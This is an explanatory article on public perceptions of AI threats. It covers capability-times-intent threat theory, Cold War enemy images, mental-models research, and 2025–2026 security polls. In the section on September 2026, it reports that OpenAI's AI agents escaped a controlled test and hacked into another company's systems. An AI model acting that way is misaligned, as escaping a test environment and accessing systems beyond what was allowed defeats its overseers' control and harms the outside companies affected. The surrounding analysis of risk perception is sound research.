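# How the public pictures harm from advanced AI, and what a taxonomy of AI threats should cover

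## What a threat is, and how societies picture a hostile state

Researchers in psychology, political science and the study of risk ask what people believe advanced AI could do to them, to their institutions and to humanity, and how those beliefs compare with what specialists think. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems that match or beat skilled people at much intellectual work, and the stronger systems that developers expect to build. The field is young, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University, still describes public understanding of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) as an emerging area of study.

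Concern about the largest harms from AI reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gathered signatures from AI experts and public figures for a short statement that placed extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. These figures measure how many people share the worry, but not what they imagine would happen. One person who agrees may picture a machine that turns on its makers, while another may picture a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot.

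Specialists have produced taxonomies of AI harm, which are sets of categories with rules for placing cases in them. Some categories recur under various names. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system, such as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Systemic harm arises from the wide use of AI, or from the combined actions of many actors, and cannot be traced to a single attacker or failure. An example would be members of a profession slowly losing their skills as they rely on AI.

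The obvious comparison for AI is the state adversary, a government that people regard as hostile and able to do harm. People have pictured hostile governments for centuries, scholars have studied those pictures since at least the 1950s, and pollsters now put AI on the same lists of threats as Russia and China.

### Harm, risk, threat and mental model

Harm is actual or possible damage to people, institutions or the environment. When a burglar breaks a window and takes a laptop, the broken window and the missing laptop are the harm. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, for instance, defines harm as realised negative impact and uses "hazard" for the probability of future harm. The wider sense is more convenient here because much of the argument about advanced AI concerns damage that has not yet happened.

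A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of writing on AI and human extinction, give the usual formula as the amount of loss times its probability. If a household has a 2% chance each year of a burglary that would cost it £3,000, the expected loss is £60 a year. Bareis et al. add that the formula is very hard to apply to extinction, where the outcome is speculative and the loss covers everyone. Risk perception is how people judge a risk, which can differ from the risk's actual size. A family that has just heard about a break-in next door may put its own chance of a burglary at one in five, even though burglaries in the area are no more common than before.

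A threat is a source of possible harm, and in security studies it is usually an actor with both the capability and the intent to cause it. A man with a crowbar who has been watching a house is a threat in this sense. A security analyst would not count an icy doorstep as a threat, because it can break someone's hip but has no intent.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which the person uses to predict it and decide what to do. Suppose a homeowner pictures burglars as strangers who come at night through the back door, and so bolts that door and leaves a lamp on. If the local burglars come at noon and try the front door, these precautions are nearly worthless, even if the homeowner knew the yearly odds of a burglary. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, a paper on a technique for eliciting mental models, describes them as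 causal beliefs that help a person work out what will happen, and that may be wrong or incomplete. It also cites a study of climate change in which people's beliefs about the cause predicted which policy they preferred. This is a good reason to study more than how worried people are, because two people who are equally afraid can want quite different things from their government if they understand the threat differently.

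### Capability times intent

Security analysts often compress the idea of a threat into a product of two terms. Helen Greenhough, a doctoral researcher at Imperial College London who had worked as a defence analyst, went looking for the origin of the rule. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on the Cold War arms race by the American political scientist J. David Singer, where it takes this form:

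*threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Suppose capability and hostile intent are each scored from 0 to 1 and then multiplied. France has a nuclear arsenal but no wish to use it on Britain, so its threat to Britain is perhaps 0.9 × 0 = 0. A handful of fanatics who want to destroy Britain but have no means of doing so score 0 × 0.9 = 0. A rival with some weapons and some hostility scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and is the only threat of the three. Adding the terms would give 0.9 for France, 0.9 for the fanatics and 1.1 for the rival, which rates a friendly neighbour almost as threatening as a hostile one. Multiplication avoids this because each term counts only to the extent that the other is present.

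A government can therefore remove a perceived threat in two ways, by taking away the other side's weapons or by changing its intentions (or at least the estimate of them). Singer's paper addressed the weapons and, according to Greenhough, concluded that states should transfer them to United Nations custody rather than dismantle them. On Greenhough's reading, the Soviet threat instead fell to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia kept thousands of warheads, so the perceived threat could rise again if estimates of Russian intentions changed, and intentions can change much faster than a country can build an arsenal.

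Both factors are estimates, so errors about weapons and errors about motives multiply. If the true values are 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. An observer who estimates each at twice its true value gets 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, four times the true figure.

The formula also leaves out harms that nobody intends. A flood has no intent, so its product is zero however many people it kills. This doesn't matter to a defence ministry, because another department handles floods. It does matter for AI, because nobody intends a systemic harm from AI either, and people dispute whether an AI system outside human control "intends" anything. Someone who thinks about AI using only Singer's two terms will see misuse but may miss these other harms. Security planners also use a wider formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which leaves more room for them.

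### Six questions, put to the Western picture of the Soviet Union

Two numbers may be enough to rank threats, but they are not enough to act on. A mental model of a threat can be tested more fully by checking whether it answers six questions: who acts, with what aim, by what route, with what harm, after what warning signs, and who responds? The list is original to this reference, and no body of research has validated it. The aim corresponds roughly to Singer's intent, and the route to his capability. The list includes warning signs and responders because, without them, people who believe there is a danger have nothing to act on.

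To a newspaper reader in Cleveland or Manchester around 1960, the Soviet Union was an actor with a name, a capital and a leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose face was in the paper most weeks. The reader would probably have said that its aim was to spread communism and dominate Europe. Western scholars argued for decades over how far Soviet policy was expansionist and how far it was defensive, so this answer was a supposition, but most readers could have given it without hesitating.

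The route was more concrete: long-range bombers, nuclear missiles, the tank divisions in East Germany, and spies. People also had a fair idea of the harm, which was the destruction of cities and perhaps of whole countries. According to Stigler (2016), some estimates of the dead in a nuclear exchange between the superpowers passed 200 million.

People rehearsed for the warning signs of an attack. They expected a crisis over Berlin first, then mobilisation, then radar warnings and sirens. Britons talked of the "four-minute warning", and American schoolchildren practised getting under their desks. People also knew that the president or prime minister, the armed forces and NATO (the Western alliance founded in 1949) would respond, and that a civil defence service with volunteers, leaflets and helmets would deal with the aftermath.

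Some of these answers were poor comfort, since a school desk, for example, does little against a nuclear blast. The picture also varied between countries and softened in the calmer years of the 1970s. Still, all six places were filled, which is unusual for a danger that hardly anyone had experienced directly.

Only part of the American picture of the Soviet Union came from Soviet conduct. The encyclopedia article *Enemy, Images of* traces American images of the enemy to the country's political values and its stereotypes of other nations. American leaders generally presented wars as fights for freedom and democracy, and described the opponent as undemocratic by nature. In the Second World War, for example, Americans imagined the Japanese as militaristic and fanatically devoted to their regime. When the adversary changed, much of this framing could be reused.

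### How an "enemy" image forms

In *National Images and International Systems* (1959), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that people act on the world as it appears to them, so their image of another nation, true or false, directly determines their behaviour. His example was Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race models, in which one country arms in reaction to the hostility it sees in the other, regardless of how hostile the other actually is.

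Image theory in international relations is an attempt to explain where such images come from. Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, start from three judgements that a person makes about another state: whether its goals present a threat or an opportunity, how strong it is compared with their own country, and how its culture compares. The combination of these judgements determines the image. People see a state as an "enemy" when they judge its goals to be threatening and its power and culture to be about equal to their own country's. The other three standard images are the "ally", the "colony" (weak, supposedly backward and open to exploitation) and the "degenerate" (strong but without the will to use its strength).

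Such an image is a schema, a set of linked beliefs in which one brings the others to mind. A person who hears only that a country is powerful and has hostile goals will tend to assume the rest, for example that its leaders are cunning and that any concession will encourage them. If this is right, the public needs very little information to form a complete picture of an adversary, which might explain how so many people could answer all six questions about a country they had never visited.

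Herrmann and his co-authors tested the idea experimentally. They checked whether the proposed components of each image went together, whether holding the image changed how people took in and interpreted new information, and whether people's foreign policy choices followed from the thoughts and feelings in the image. Three of the four images turned out to be unified schemata, and even inexperienced analysts used them. For the enemy image, people's feelings and beliefs together predicted which policy they chose.

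It is less certain how far this holds outside the laboratory. *National Images as Integrated Schemas* recounts that earlier experiments in this tradition gave participants explicit descriptions of fictitious countries. Such experiments can show that people form an image of a country when given the parts of that image, but participants know nothing about an invented country from history or the news. The same paper describes experiments in which Castano, Bonacossa and Gries used a real country and flashed adjectives belonging to the ally, enemy or dependent image too briefly for participants to notice. Participants then rated the country in line with those adjectives, and in the second experiment the images accounted for shifts in their policy preferences. However, subliminal priming has a poor record of replication in psychology, so the result deserves less confidence than one obtained by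 a more ordinary method.

All of these experiments were about countries, and it is an open question whether people would apply the enemy image to software. They might well see it as powerful, and perhaps as having hostile goals, but it is hard to say what the equivalent of culture would be.

### When the shared picture is wrong

A picture of a threat can be complete and still be false. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many American officials, journalists and politicians came to believe that it was building intercontinental missiles far faster than the United States. Some forecasts gave it hundreds by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. After satellite photographs began to come in, an American intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United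 States was ahead.

A voter who held this belief in 1960 would have easily passed the six-question test. The mistake was about the route, and it inflated Singer's capability term, perhaps tenfold if one counts only intercontinental missiles. The test measures whether a picture is complete enough to use. The picture's accuracy must be checked separately against evidence, which in this case had to come from satellites.

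Boulding supposed that images would become more accurate in the long run, provided that people revised them in the right direction when their expectations failed. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave reasons to expect this to happen slowly. In a research note of the late 1960s, he discussed a group of theorists, including Singer and Boulding, who had analysed the Cold War in terms of misperception. He proposed that even sensible, honest decision-makers fit new information into the image they already have, and tend to see other states as more hostile and better coordinated than they are. Someone with a firm enemy image will read a new missile as preparation for an attack, and a troop withdrawal as a trick or a sign of weakness, so neither event counts against the image. *Deterrence and Perception*, also by Jervis, describes how deterrence can fail when the two sides hold different beliefs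 about how great the losses from a conflict would be, or how likely those losses are. One side may have an accurate picture and still fail to deter the other, because the other is acting on a different picture.

Stigler treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case of inflated threat. Kennedy privately put the chance of war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. Yet on Stigler's account, the Soviet missiles in Cuba had only a fraction of NATO's striking power and would have made the United States only slightly more vulnerable. One can object that missiles so close to Florida cut the warning time, and that Kennedy had to think about what Moscow would try next. Even so, it is fair to ask why a leader would start a confrontation at those odds.

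It is just as possible to underestimate a hostile state. Yarhi-Milo, writing on how governments judge an adversary's intentions, remarks that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if British decision-makers had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's aims in the 1930s. Distrusting enemy images as a general policy is therefore a mistake, because the enemy is sometimes worse than the image.

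### What people believe and what institutions hold

"Society's picture of a threat" can mean people's beliefs, or arrangements that keep working whether or not most people think about them. The beliefs can be collective. *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research* uses the term "public mental model" for what emerges when people who interact come to share their individual models of a situation, often without meaning to. The arrangements include radar stations, war plans, budget lines, evacuation routes, and officials whose job is to keep watch.

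In the Soviet case, public belief in the threat and arrangements to protect against it both existed and mostly matched, though they did not have to. A citizen who had no idea how radar worked still benefited from the warning system because somebody else knew. Arrangements can also lapse while the belief remains. Britain stood down its Civil Defence Corps in 1968, yet fear of nuclear war was widespread there again in the early 1980s. Officials can be wrong about a threat too, and some of the worst forecasts of the missile gap came from inside the American government.

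The two can also conflict. *The Cost of Dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents were more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary after politicians had described it in dehumanising terms, and the images took hold more strongly when the politicians were Republicans. Politicians do change their language and cooperate with adversaries when security interests call for it, the paper notes, but their voters may still hold the old image.

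The distinction affects how to read surveys about AI, because a poll reaches only individuals. If most respondents cannot say who would respond to an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, they may not know which body is responsible, or there may be no such body, in which case they are right not to name one. Finding out which requires looking at statutes, budgets and emergency plans.

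### Comparing lay beliefs with an expert diagram

The most thorough technique for finding out how people picture a hazard is the mental-models method, which the engineer Granger Morgan, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and two co-authors set out in the book *Risk Communication*. Researchers begin with what experts know about how the hazard arises and what can stop it. They put this into an influence diagram, a chart in which each node is a factor and each arrow means that one factor affects another. They then hold open-ended interviews with lay people, which the chapter *Mental Models Interviews* (2012) calls the critical first step in learning what people already know. The interviewer asks the respondent to talk about the hazard and avoids supplying ideas. The researchers compare the answers with the diagram to find links that people miss or get wrong, and beliefs that the diagram doesn't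 include. They use a structured questionnaire with a larger sample to find out how common each belief is before they write a leaflet or warning and test it. In early work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, such interviews found that some people thought the gas contaminated a house permanently. A person who believes this has little reason to test for radon, even if a leaflet gives a high risk figure.

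The method transfers fairly well to other subjects. Dutch researchers used its first three steps in *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*. They drafted a diagram from public-health material and corrected it in discussions with experts. Because medical staff had little time, the researchers then replaced the interviews with written questions, first open-ended and later multiple-choice.

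No published study appears to have applied the full method to catastrophic risk from AI, though several come close. In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) compared how the public and developers in Singapore think about AI, but only in self-driving vehicles. In *Reflection of its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts about AI in general. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts rate scenarios from a set of 71, one of which was that AI considers humans a threat. The ratings show how likely and how risky people found the idea, but not how they thought it would come about. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their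 view of the extinction statement in their own words. Its researchers then coded the reasons of those who disagreed, but had no expert diagram to compare them with.

The diagram may be the harder half of the work, because experts on AI disagree about what kind of thing they are dealing with, whereas experts on radon agree about how the gas gets into a cellar. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, sorts their beliefs into two clusters, AI as a tool and AI as an agent. Bareis and his co-authors read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented literature with many bold and unsupported claims. Their search dates from September 2024 and excluded work without peer review, where they say most of this debate takes place, so it may understate how much agreement there is.

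Two existing papers could serve as drafts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models pathways to catastrophic harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines several routes to extinction or collapse, and the safeguards that might fail along the way, because a single autonomous "rogue AI" cannot represent them all. A researcher could likewise draw one diagram for each route, which would at least confine the disagreement to particular arrows. The interviews with laypeople to compare with such diagrams are still missing.

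## Security surveys that rank AI beside hostile states

Pollsters who study national security now list AI alongside war, terrorism and foreign governments, and ask people to rate every item on the same scale. In Australia in July 2025, AI ranked first of 15 threats, ahead of economic crisis and foreign interference. In the G7 countries a few months later, it ranked 17th of 32, one place below China. The two lists described AI in quite different words, which probably explains a good part of the gap, though Australians may also worry more about AI than people in the G7 countries do.

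### First of 15 threats in Australia

The largest of these studies is *No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026), from the National Security College at the Australian National University (ANU). It reports three waves of polling, in November 2024, July 2025 and February 2026, with more than 20,000 respondents in total. The sample is better than most because the fieldwork company recruits its panel at random by telephone and post instead of taking volunteers from the web. In the first two waves, respondents rated 15 threats to Australia over the next ten years on a five-point scale. Only the two ends of the scale were labelled in November 2024, but every point was labelled in July 2025, from "no threat at all" to "major threat".

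In July 2025, 77% of respondents rated AI-enabled attacks a moderate or major threat. A severe economic crisis followed at 75%, then disruption to critical supplies (74%), disinformation (73%) and interference by a foreign country in Australian politics, government, economy or society (72%). A foreign military attack came last at 42%. AI and climate change were the only threats that more people called major than moderate. AI had also led the list in November 2024, when 74% chose one of the top two points on the scale.

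The July wave collected more detail than most threat polls. Respondents were given five threats, chosen at random from those they had not rated "no threat at all", and judged how likely each was within five years, how bad the consequences would be, and how well prepared Australia was. About 2,000 people therefore judged each threat.

| July 2025 | AI-enabled attack | Foreign interference | Foreign military attack |
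|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or major threat in the next ten years | 77% | 72% | 42% |
| Likely, very likely or almost certain within five years | 89% | 86% | 45% |
| Major or catastrophic consequences | 62% | 61% | 80% |
| Catastrophic consequences alone | 13% | 12% | 36% |
| Australia "not prepared at all" or "slightly prepared" | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Australia "very" or "fully" prepared | 4% | 7% | 10% |

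Australians thus expect an AI-enabled attack but mostly don't expect it to be a catastrophe. They think of a military attack the other way round. AI resembles foreign interference on every measure except preparedness, where it has the worst result of all 15 threats. (One passage of the ANU report gives the likelihood for AI as 82%, but its chart and its summary both support 89%.)

The likelihood figures need careful reading because respondents could answer only unlikely, likely, very likely or almost certain. Three of those four answers count towards the total, and none fits someone who puts the chance at one in three. The survey also didn't ask the 9% who had called a foreign military attack no threat at all how likely one was. If they are all counted as "unlikely", the 45% falls to about 41% (0.91 × 45). Only 1% had said AI was no threat, so its figure hardly changes. Neither problem changes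 the order of the threats, but the table doesn't show that nine in ten Australians have made a forecast.

General anxiety also raises the ratings. Among the half of respondents who said they were worried about national security, 87% rated an AI-enabled attack a serious threat, but this group also rated foreign interference (86%) and economic crisis (84%) higher than other respondents did.

The November 2024 questionnaire opened with a question about what came to mind at the words "national security", before respondents had seen any list. Among the specific topics, 15% mentioned terrorism, 14% borders, 12% the armed forces and 10% cyber security. The ANU team's chart of the most frequent words includes "China", "spies", "invasion" and "cyber", but neither "AI" nor "artificial". Yet the same respondents later put AI at the top of the list. They evidently regard AI as serious once someone raises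 it, but don't yet think of it as part of national security.

### What the focus groups had in mind

In November 2025, moderators held eight online discussions with 37 of the survey's respondents, grouped by age and sex. When participants discussed AI, they mostly talked about fraud, including cloned voices of relatives, deepfakes of celebrities selling bogus investments, and phishing emails that looked exactly like real ones. A nurse from Queensland said her husband had lost about $60,000 to an AI scam on Facebook.

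This mental model is fairly complete. A criminal who wants money uses a fake video to empty someone's savings, and the warning sign is an offer from a famous person. But it covers only one kind of misuse, which is small in scale compared with what "national security threat" suggests. Beyond fraud and disinformation, the discussions became vague. A former soldier praised AI's uses in health and then said that "we've got no idea what it's capable of".

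Participants were not much clearer about hostile states. They mentioned Russian meddling in American elections and Chinese influence, but could seldom explain how a foreign government would interfere in Australia. They felt overwhelmed by false information and had little idea who was producing it. War was among the topics they discussed least, and two of the eight groups never raised it. Australians today therefore have a less detailed picture of their adversaries than a newspaper reader in 1960 had of the Soviet Union.

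Participants trusted the country's intelligence and police agencies to respond to threats, often without knowing what those agencies did, though some could name them. They expected much less on technology. They wanted regulation but doubted that it could keep up, and thought criminals would always be "one step ahead".

The discussions involved only 37 people, too few to represent the country. They were also not entirely spontaneous, because the moderators showed each group the threats that people of its age and sex had rated highest. Still, they are the best available evidence of what the 77% of Australians had in mind, and they suggest that people were thinking of scams much more than of anything like a military threat.

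### AI, Russia and China on one scale

The ANU list mentions "a foreign country" but names none. The *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) allows a comparison with particular states. It comes from the Munich Security Conference, which holds an annual meeting of ministers, generals and diplomats. The consultancy Kekst CNC surveyed 11,099 people in 11 countries between 5 and 25 November 2025. The countries were the G7 plus Brazil, India, China and South Africa, which the index calls the "BICS" countries (the BRICS group without Russia). Respondents rated 32 risks to their own country, including Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" as separate items.

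For every risk, respondents answered five questions:

- how great a risk it posed overall, from 0 to 10
- whether the risk would increase or decrease in the next year (trajectory)
- how bad the damage would be, from 0 to 10 (severity)
- when it was likely to happen or become a major risk (imminence)
- how prepared the country was, from 0 to 10

The researchers convert each answer to a scale of 0 to 10 on which a higher number is worse, average each question over the country, add the five averages and double the sum:

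*index score = 2 × (overall + trajectory + severity + imminence + unpreparedness)*

The published charts give only finished scores, not the five averages behind them, so this example uses an invented respondent. Suppose a woman in Munich rates AI 6 for overall risk and 6 for severity. She thinks the risk will "increase a little", the second of five answers, which converts to 7.5. She expects it to become major "in the next five years", the third of eight answers running from "now or in the next few months" to "never". If the steps are equal, that converts to (8 − 3) ÷ 7 × 10, or about 7.1. She gives Germany 3 out of 10 for preparedness, which becomes 7 when reversed. Her total is 6 + 7.5 + 6 + 7.1 + 7 = 33.6, which is doubled to give a score of 67.

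Because the formula adds the answers, a risk can score highly without threatening much damage. If the woman changed only her answer on severity, from 6 to 0, her score would still be 55. Singer's formula multiplies, so a single zero would make the result zero. Equal scores on the index can therefore reflect very different judgements. For example, AI and Iran could score the same even if people saw AI as a growing danger that nobody is ready for and Iran as a severe but distant one.

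Among G7 publics in 2025, AI ranked 17th, up from 29th in 2021. Cyberattacks, an economic or financial crisis and disinformation from enemies took the first three places. Russia was eighth, down from second a year earlier, while China was 16th and Iran 29th. In the BICS countries, AI ranked 18th, up from 23rd, ahead of China (25th), Russia (29th) and Iran (30th). That order reflects the BICS countries' relations with those three states as much as their views of AI. Chinese respondents also did not rate China, and the organisers advise caution with the answers from China, where people may not feel free to speak.

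AI's rise in the G7 ranking may be less dramatic than it looks, because a rank can improve when other items fall. A future pandemic dropped from 6th to 24th as Covid receded, and biological and chemical weapons dropped seven places each, so AI passed all three. It also passed Iran, which was seven places above AI in 2021 and is now 12 places below it.

Scores are more informative than ranks. In Germany, AI scored about 53, close to China (52) but far below Russia (71). Britain was similar, with AI at about 56, China at 57 and Russia at 69. In Canada, AI scored slightly above Russia, at about 54 to 52, but a two-point difference means very little with roughly 1,000 respondents per country. Overall, these publics rate AI as about as serious a risk as China. In most of Europe, they rate it well below Russia, which has been fighting a war on the continent since 2022.

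### New AI fears in the American top ten

Researchers at Chapman University have asked Americans about their fears almost every year since 2014. For the latest edition, the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026), from the Washington State radio station KPQ, lists the top ten by the share of people who said they were afraid or very afraid. Corrupt government officials came first (61.1%), followed by American involvement in another world war (58%). AI harming the political process was third (51.9%), AI hurting the economy seventh (49.7%) and a terrorist attack tenth (47.3%).

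Popular Science also gives 51.9% for world war, the same as AI, but this is a misprint, since KPQ and Gazzetta.gr both have 58%. The magazine reports a margin of error of 3.79 percentage points either way, and it rightly calls the order of the third to tenth fears a toss-up. The survey shows that about half of American adults fear what AI will do to politics and about half fear what it will do to the economy, but it doesn't show that they fear AI more than a terrorist attack.

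Chapman University's researchers asked about AI in 2024 and 2025, although several reports treated 2026 as the first year they did so. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) puts fear of AI replacing people in the workforce at 46.8%, and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) puts it at 49.2%. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), which ranks the 2025 results, lists this fear 17th, directly below North Korea using nuclear weapons (49.8%).

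In 2026 the researchers added items on AI's harm to politics and to the economy, and these new items reached the top ten. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* places the older fear about jobs somewhere in the top 25, below AI's harm to the environment, which was about 19th. So the only AI item carried over from earlier surveys did not rise in the ranking. Americans may well have become more afraid of AI between 2025 and 2026, but AI's arrival in the top ten is poor evidence of it.

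The survey also found that 46% of people who use AI at least weekly fear its effect on politics, against 55% of those who never use it. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who already fear AI may avoid it, but a single poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How the wording moves the rank

Respondents can rate only what the pollster has written, and pollsters have written some very different things. The items differ most in how much of the threat they describe:

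| Survey | Item | Who acts | By what route | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medcalf and colleagues | "The use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses" | Someone unnamed | An attack with AI, of any kind | Harm to people or businesses |
| Munich Security Conference | "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Munich Security Conference | "Russia" | A named state | Not stated | Not stated |
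| Chapman survey, 2026 | AI harming the political process | AI, or people using it | Not stated | Damage to politics |
| Lowy Institute | "Cyberattacks from other countries" | Foreign states or people in them | Cyberattack | Not stated |

The last row comes from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that has polled the country on foreign policy since 2005. The list in its *Threats to Australia's vital interests* (2026) has 13 items and does not include AI. Cyberattacks from other countries rank first, with 62% of Australians calling them a critical threat, compared with 49% for North Korea's nuclear programme and 38% for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The institute asked about AI elsewhere in the questionnaire. *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,013 respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up 12 points since 2024, and groups the result with migration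 and cultural diversity under "societal issues". Someone who read only the threat list would conclude that AI hardly concerns Australians, although it had topped the ANU list a year earlier.

In the ANU wording, a human attacker uses AI as a weapon against Australians, which fits the usual idea of a security threat. The list has no option for respondents who fear that AI systems will escape human control or that AI will gradually make people worse at their jobs.

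The Munich wording doesn't specify an attacker or any other detail, and it joins two subjects with a slash. A respondent may think of armed drones, robots in a car factory or a system that defeats its makers, and all three count toward the same score. The item leaves room for loss of control, but nobody can tell how many people meant that.

No pollster appears to have tested the effect of these wordings directly by giving each version to half of one sample, but the ANU surveys come close. For the third wave, in February 2026, the researchers dropped the AI item and asked about "a major cyberattack targeting Australian people or businesses". The share calling this a moderate or major threat was 78%, against 77% for AI seven months earlier. The comparison is reasonably fair, because two items that kept the same wording, pandemics and unprecedented natural disasters, moved by only about a point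 between the waves. However, the third list was shorter, and the mood had changed after the terrorist attack at Bondi in December 2025, which raised concern about terrorism from 59% to 72%.

The near-identical totals suggest that many respondents treated "AI attack" as another name for cyberattack. Medcalf and colleagues concede this possibility in their note on the study's limits, but cite the focus groups as evidence that people had particular AI threats in mind. The word "AI" did seem to make the threat more serious to some respondents. In July 2025, 40% called the AI item a *major* threat, compared with 34% for the cyberattack item in February.

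The Munich results fit the same explanation. That survey lists cyberattacks and AI separately, and G7 publics rank cyberattacks first and AI 17th. If AI ranks high in Australia largely because people fear hacking and online fraud, we would expect it to rank lower when hacking is listed separately. The two studies cover different countries, so this comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who cites the Australian figure as evidence that the public fears advanced AI should explain why asking about cyberattacks produces almost the same number.

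### Which of the six questions a high rank answers

A high rank shows that people regard something as serious. Of the six questions, it bears most directly on the one about harm, but it mostly measures how large the harm would be. When Germans rate the damage from AI on a scale of 0 to 10, they indicate how bad it would be but not whether it would involve lost jobs, a rigged election or deaths.

Some of what these surveys seem to show about the public's view of AI comes from the wording of the questions. The ANU item described someone using AI to attack, so the 77% result does not show that respondents would have described AI that way themselves. The Chapman item likewise presented the harm as political.

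The extra questions in the Australian and Munich surveys, on imminence and preparedness, don't cover warning signs or responders. People who expect an AI crisis within five years may have no idea what its first week would look like. The preparedness questions measure how ready people think the country is, but not whom they expect to act. The 68% of Australians who see little or no preparation for AI attacks might blame the police, the banks, the technology companies or the lack of a dedicated agency, and each complaint would call for a different remedy.

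The item "Russia" gives respondents no more detail than "artificial intelligence", but they can fill in the rest for Russia because they have seen its president, its army and its war in Ukraine on the news. Image theory, which holds that one belief about a state calls up the rest, would predict the same. Russia's score of 71 in Germany probably rests on a picture that most Germans share, at least in outline, while AI's 53 may average the answers of people who are thinking about quite different things. The Munich organisers also asked respondents whether each of a long list of countries was an ally or a threat, a question that makes sense for a government but has no obvious equivalent for AI.

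A pollster could easily remedy this by following the rating with an open question, such as "Who would do this, and how?", and coding the replies. This is feasible on a large sample, since Medcalf and colleagues had nearly 6,000 open replies on what "national security" brings to mind. Their questionnaires included no such question about AI, so their only open responses on that subject came from the 37 people in the focus groups, who talked mainly about scams.

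## American polls after the warnings of September 2026

The Australian, Munich and Chapman surveys all finished before September 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies began telling Americans bluntly that the technology might kill everyone. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), agreed that AI could kill humanity and personally put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the most vocal advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

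Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking American companies to slow down together. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The same article reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about a slowdown.

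### What Americans told the pollsters

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which several news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

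News outlets interpreted the top answer differently. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) says the 17% believe that AI almost certainly *will* destroy humanity, while Landymore's article says they are almost certain that it *could*. A person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to, just as most people are certain that a loaded gun could kill someone but few expect the one in a neighbour's safe to.

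CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans are very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". "Could" and "potentially" both soften the claim, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say they are somewhat concerned.

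Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so; 52% chose humans and 33% chose autonomous agents. Even if everyone in the 33% was also among the 73% concerned about survival, at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents. That is over half of the concerned group, so many of them probably have people misusing AI in mind. But the 33% is a poor measure of how many people fear autonomous AI at all, because Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two. CBS asked about each fear separately and found that a majority held each.

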